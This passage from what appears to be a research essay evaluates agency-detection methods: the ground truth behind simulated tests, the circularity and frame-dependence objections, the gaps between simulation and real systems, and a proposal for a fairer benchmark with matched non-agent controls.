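| CliffWorld | given | reward that produced the policy | no | nearly random policies only | partly; other goals can fit better |
| Mouse on ice | variables given, agent found | structure assumed in a worked example | yes | a causal chain without decisions | yes, on paper |
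| Block-catching animats | given | wiring and selection rule | for some measures | none | not attempted |
| Unlabelled controllers | found | the simulation's code | no | none | proposed only |
| Video games | found, then matched to agents by probes or by eye | recorded actions and goals | no | none deliberate | yes, by probes trained on true goals |
| Cradle, fuse, attractor and cell | found | intuition | no | no agents to compare with | not attempted |
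| Cellular-automaton particles | filter marks points, viewer joins them | catalogues | for one filter | a rule with no known particles | not attempted |
| Parity rule | parent given, copies followed | proof | yes | none | not attempted |

Nobody has yet produced a list of agents and their goals from unlabelled data alone. The triangle, CliffWorld and mouse tests produce goals, but the experimenters supplied the system or at least its variables. The methods that start with less, such as Zarncke's clustering and the cellular-automaton filters, don't produce goals. Muppidi's model comes closest, but the probes that read out its goals were trained on the right answers.

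The ground truth also tends to be most reliable where it has least to do with agency, as with the code that groups a controller's columns or the catalogues of gliders. Worked examples and proofs are the only support for the two criteria that depend most on interventions, the ones for the mouse and the parity rule.

The tests are weakest on negative controls. The triangle's detector correctly classified all three of its controls as non-agents. Even if those paths were a random sample of non-agents, which they aren't, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 63% would have a 5% chance of the same result. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester would need to run the detector on 299 non-agents without a false alarm.

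### The circularity argument

A sceptic could argue that more controls wouldn't help, because the whole procedure is circular:

1. To score a detector, we need entities whose status as agents we already know.
2. In a simulation, the designer supplies this status by applying some notion of agency.
3. The detector applies a formal version of some notion of agency.
4. If the two notions pick out the same entities in the simulated world, the detector agrees with the designer, whether or not either notion is right.

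So agreement shows at most that the two notions match in that world.

The argument fits the steered triangle well, and the triangle's wall-following path shows how a test can become circular. Orseau and colleagues write that this path seems more agent-like than running in circles or moving at random, but that it "seems to lose its agency aspect" once it is described by a simple reactive rule. They therefore count the triangle as a device because a short device description exists, which is also what their detector measures. If they had kept to their first impression, the same output would have counted as a miss.

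The mouse test has a similar problem, since one of its five assumptions is that only decisions have the kind of incoming arrow the algorithm uses to identify them. The parity rule has no separate label, because Doubrovinski derives the four individuals from the definition. The number of exact copies would be an obvious independent label, but step 12 has sixteen copies of the glider shape, and nothing in the simulation shows whether four or sixteen is the right number of individuals.

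However, the second premise is false for CliffWorld. The reward that produced the policy is in the code, and would be there even if nobody called the policy an agent. A circular test could hardly have shown that another utility function predicts the policy better than the planted reward, as this test did, or that Zarncke's method merges controllers that the code keeps separate.

In both of these tests, unlike the triangle test, the label came from information the detector didn't have. The experimenter and the detector both relied on the triangle's path, so they were likely to agree. If the label comes from a program's source code and the detector is given only the program's movements, agreement shows that the program's goal leaves a trace in those movements. This is a real finding because it could have been false, but it doesn't show that "contains a goal" is the correct definition of an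 agent.

A label can also stop being independent of the detector after the run, as it did when Zarncke accepted the merging of identical solar panels. Revising a label may be justified, but a researcher who does so only when the detector disagrees with it will end up with a perfect score.

### Whether there is a fact to recover

Independent labels help only if there is a fact about whether a system is an agent. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) treat goals and beliefs as an optional way to describe a system, and they prove that every system can be described this way.

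Their proof assumes that the observer knows the system's complete policy, meaning what it would do after any sequence of inputs, so the result doesn't depend on a shortage of data. They then look for an environment the system might believe it is in and a success event that may or may not happen at each step. If the system's policy maximizes the chance of at least one success in that environment, the system behaves as if it had a goal.

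Every system can meet this condition. If success is impossible whatever the system does, all policies are equally good. For any deterministic system, there is also an environment in which its actual policy is the only best one, because any departure from it makes success permanently impossible. The harbour's lighthouse lamp can therefore be assigned the goal of turning through exactly the angles it does. McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for the hope that agents behave in some distinctive way, and they name the Bayesian detector for the triangle as an approach that would have to overcome it.

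We can't exclude such goals by requiring that the beliefs we ascribe to a system change sensibly when it observes something new. If a belief and a goal make a policy optimal now, an updated version of them always makes the rest of the policy optimal at the next step. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that the system also has to assume that it hasn't succeeded yet. The guarantee can fail only for systems with limits, such as a poor memory.

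A better reply is that two descriptions can both fit the same behavior and still differ in how well they predict. Suppose a triangle moves through a maze of 100 cells. The goal of making a specified move in each cell takes 200 bits to write down, 2 for each cell, and is no shorter than a table of the triangle's moves. "Reach the blue balloon" takes 2 bits if there are four balloons. The two descriptions make different predictions once someone moves the balloon.

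McGregor and colleagues more or less accept this. They list as a limitation that their framework can't tell which descriptions are better, and they doubt that anyone would gain much from explaining a real agent's behavior by saying it believes it must act exactly as it does. They suspect that limits on memory and computation will separate the useful descriptions from the useless ones. Their theorem also lets the observer choose both the environment and the goal. In a simulation, the designer knows the environment, which rules out many of the stranger interpretations, though the observer can still posit a goal that rewards each move the agent actually makes.

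*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* gives a different reason for doubt. Any verdict depends on choices that the paper calls arbitrary, such as where to draw the system's boundary. The boundary around a person who feels their way with a stick could include the stick or leave it out. When a wrecking ball hits a wall, the wall could count as performing the action of falling over, although most of us would trace the action to the ball and its operator. A policy that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive if adaptation means any change in output, and fixed if adaptation requires a change in the rule.

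A verdict that is relative to such a frame can still be checked. Once a tester has stated the boundary, the variables and what counts as adaptation, a detector can give a wrong answer, just as an instrument can give the wrong speed for a ferry relative to the quay. The paper also claims only that, for many or nearly all systems, at least two frames give different verdicts, which leaves open how often reasonable frames disagree. A tester could measure this by drawing each entity's boundary in ten plausible ways and counting the verdicts that change. The paper suggests that one might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, and that choice would no longer be arbitrary.

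The other reply points to interventions. If someone rewires the rudders of two ferries so that port means starboard, one may learn to steer again while the other goes in circles. The log will show this difference regardless of anyone's views on agency. The no-go theorem still holds, because a complete policy includes how a ferry behaves after the rewiring, so both ferries can still be interpreted in terms of goals. But the experiment does show that they belong to two different classes of system. That difference matters to passengers, even though whether to reserve the word "agent" for one class is a matter of definition.

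*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* holds that measuring goal-directedness shows only how well a model fits a system. This is compatible with both replies, because a fit can be good or bad and can get worse when circumstances change.

### From simulations to real systems

Rajcic and Søgaard nevertheless recommend simulations, where researchers can look for features such as persistence without ascribing goals to anything. They add that a simulation's value depends on how well it represents real life, a problem the philosopher Emily Sullivan calls link uncertainty. For agency detectors, there are several reasons to expect a gap between simulation and real life.

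In a simulation, each variable usually describes one thing, because a programmer defined it that way. Real instruments often combine several things in one variable. Suppose a light on the tug is on half the time and an alarm on the buoy is independently on in one step out of ten. A recorder's first column stores whether the light is on, and its second stores whether exactly one of the two signals is on. No information is lost, because the alarm can be worked out from the two columns. But the columns share 0.53 bits of information, while the light and the alarm share none. A method that groups columns by mutual information could therefore group the tug with the buoy.

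Doubrovinski states this problem in general form. The preprint's definitions give nearly the same results after the cells of an automaton are renamed or rearranged, but this guarantee doesn't cover recodings that merge several cells into one. If any reversible recoding of whole configurations is allowed, a recording no longer has separate parts, and nobody could tell two copies from one.

Simulators also record everything, so the experimenters know all eight units of a block-catching animat. A harbour log might lack the timetable that both ferries follow, which would make the ferries seem to influence each other. Even with complete data, scores calculated from a recording partly reflect the task, as Albantakis found, and the causal versions of these scores require setting the system to each of its possible states. An eight-unit brain has 256 possible states, while the 302 neurons of the roundworm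 *C. elegans* would have about 8 × 10^90 even if each were simply on or off.

Interventions are easier to carry out in a program than elsewhere. The mouse on ice could require up to 640 experiments, and the mouse needs time to adapt after each change. If a real mouse needed a day to adapt each time, the experiments would take 21 months. A real mouse would also get older and remember the previous experiments, whereas a simulated mouse starts each one in the same condition.

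Engineers who grade the autonomy of robots and vehicles face a related problem, although they use "autonomy" in a different sense. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) reports that existing methods work during design or testing, and that none measures autonomy by observing systems in real-world use.

Most of the test worlds also contain only a handful of entities, so a detector with a false-alarm rate too high for practical use may raise no false alarms in them. The harbour's sixteen columns form 65,535 possible groups, of which three are agents. A detector that examined every group and wrongly flagged one non-agent in a hundred would report about 655 agents that don't exist.

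A real agent may also be spread over many machines. Suppose a planning program on one computer chooses port or starboard at random at each step, and a second computer carries out the choice one step later. The two computers' columns share no information at any single step, so a detector that only compares columns within a step would treat them as unrelated systems. Comparing each action with the previous step's plan recovers the full 1 bit. But if network delays make half of the commands arrive after two steps instead of one, that comparison recovers only 0.19 bits. The detector would have to search over delays as well as groupings, and most of the nine tests assume a single clock for the whole world.

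An agent's parts can also move. An operator may move the planner to another computer while it is running, and the old computer may then become part of a different agent. If two hundred copies of a program share one database, it isn't clear how many agents a correct answer should list. Disturbing one copy would show whether the others are affected, but the effect might not appear until they next read the database. None of the nine tests includes cases like these.

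### Why failures are more informative

Simulations make most things easier for a detector, so passing a simulated test is only weak evidence that it will work on real systems, and failing is stronger evidence that it won't. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a detector has a 30% chance of working on real systems before it is tested. A detector that works would pass the simulated test 95% of the time, but one that doesn't would still pass 60% of the time because the test is easy. A pass would then raise the probability that the detector works from 30% to about 40%, and a failure would lower it to about 5%.

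A harder test changes the first of these results. If well-chosen non-agents let a useless detector pass only 10% of the time, a pass would raise the probability to 80%. Adding difficult controls is therefore worth more than adding more obvious agents.

A failure in a simulation is also easier to diagnose. Orseau and colleagues could see that the triangle looked like a device to the detector because their model didn't allow for a change of goal, and they could add that possibility and run the detector again. When a detector gives a strange answer about an ant colony, nobody can check it against the ants' actual goals.

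Not every failure counts against the detector. The label may be wrong, or may rest on a different definition of agency from the detector's, as it would for a thermostat. The simulated world may also violate a condition that the detector's inventors stated. A few detection problems are also harder in simulations than in the real world. For example, two programmed solar panels can respond identically forever, while real panels collect different amounts of dirt, which creates differences that an observer can use.

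### Comparisons on shared worlds

No one seems to have published a benchmark that runs several agency detectors on the same worlds. Most benchmarks with "agent" in their names measure how well language models carry out tasks, which presupposes that the models are the right things to test.

Work on animats comes closest. *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats* compares how several measures of complexity change as animats adapt to a task that requires memory. Albantakis later calculated a larger set of measures for the path-following agents and released the programs and the agents so that others can add to both. The set includes information-based and causal measures, as well as simple properties of the wiring diagram, such as the size of the largest group of units that can all reach one another.

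This is a good basis for comparing measures, but it can't show which of them detects agents. Every entity in it is a designated agent, so it can't test for false alarms. Someone must also tell the software how many sensors, motors and hidden units each system has, which means drawing the boundary first. The scores also have no correct values to compare them with. The information shared by sensors and motors, for example, may fall as animats get better at a task that requires memory, because they rely less on what they sense at that moment.

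### A fairer test

A benchmark for detectors could use many small harbours, with an answer sheet that avoids the word "agent". The sheet would list, for each entity, the columns that belong to its program, whether the program contains a score and a planner, what the score rewards, and which other entities can influence it. Developers would state in advance which of these entries their detector should recover and what frame the detector uses.

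The non-agents should resemble the agents as closely as possible. For example, one could build three tugs that produce exactly the same log in an undisturbed harbour. The first keeps learning and planning, the second uses a fixed table of moves that an identical planner computed earlier, and the third replays a recording of the planner's rudder commands.

| Tug | Someone moves a barge | Someone permanently reverses the rudder |
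|---|---|---|
| Learning planner | goes to the barge's new position | steers badly at first, then recovers |
| Fixed table | goes to the barge's new position | steers badly and doesn't recover |
| Recording | follows its old route | follows a mirror image of its old route |

The fixed table would probably count as an agent under behavioural criteria, though it wouldn't under Kenton and colleagues' criterion. The test doesn't depend on which criterion is right, because it measures whether a detector predicts the right entries in the table.

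Before any disturbance, no observer can distinguish the three tugs, and a fair test would give better scores to detectors whose probabilities reflect this. The logarithmic score does so because its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability a detector assigned to the correct answer. If the question is whether a tug is still planning, a detector that assigns a probability of one third to each tug gets an average penalty of 0.64 nats. The average penalty is 4.6 nats for a detector that assigns 0.999 to each, the probability that Orseau and colleagues' detector gave for the triangle on its way to the magenta balloon.

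Other controls should include objects that particular detectors are likely to mistake for agents. A method that searches for responses to changed consequences can mistake a ball in a bowl for an agent, and one that searches for recovery after a push can make the same error with a buoy. Some harbours should contain no agents. The tests should also include a crude baseline, such as a program that calls every moving group of columns an agent. This baseline would never miss a moving agent, so a detector has to beat it by raising fewer false alarms.

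A test with copies needs two versions, one in which the copies are separate and one in which a connection between them carries nothing during the recording. Only an intervention can tell such versions apart, as Doubrovinski proves for a pair of automata. Detectors that only observe should therefore be able to answer "undecidable" and receive credit for it. For interacting agents, the designer could vary how often two ferries compete for the same berth, from never to always. The resulting curve would show how much interaction there can be before a detector merges the two ferries into one agent, which is more useful than a single success or failure.

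Doubrovinski describes two ways of putting a membrane into a cellular automaton that don't work as intended. If the membrane consists of ordinary cell states, an experimenter who overwrites a window at random will almost certainly make a hole in it. If the rule makes the membrane permanent and inert, the enclosed region is disconnected from the rest, and a detector can find the boundary from the wiring diagram. A serious test would have to wait for a membrane that repairs itself.

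The inventors of a detector could practise on a public set of harbours, but somebody else should write the harbours used for scoring, using a different program. These should include rarely changing variables, mixed columns and agents that run on several machines with irregular delays. The organisers could publish a cryptographic hash of the labels before the run, so that anyone could later verify that the labels hadn't changed. Inventors could dispute a label, but the original score would be published alongside their objection.

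All detectors should receive the same number of recorded steps. Detectors that only observe, those that set variables and those that change rules should be ranked separately, and each detector that intervenes should get a fixed number of experiments. Sixty harbours with five non-agents each would provide the 300 controls needed to detect a false-alarm rate above 1%. More harbours would be better, because errors within one harbour are likely to share a cause. Hits, misses, false alarms, splits and merges should be counted separately.

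Goals need to be tested after the detector has given its answer. In some harbours, the south quay would stay closed throughout the recording. The organisers would then open the quay and compare the tug's next hundred trips with those predicted from the reported goal.
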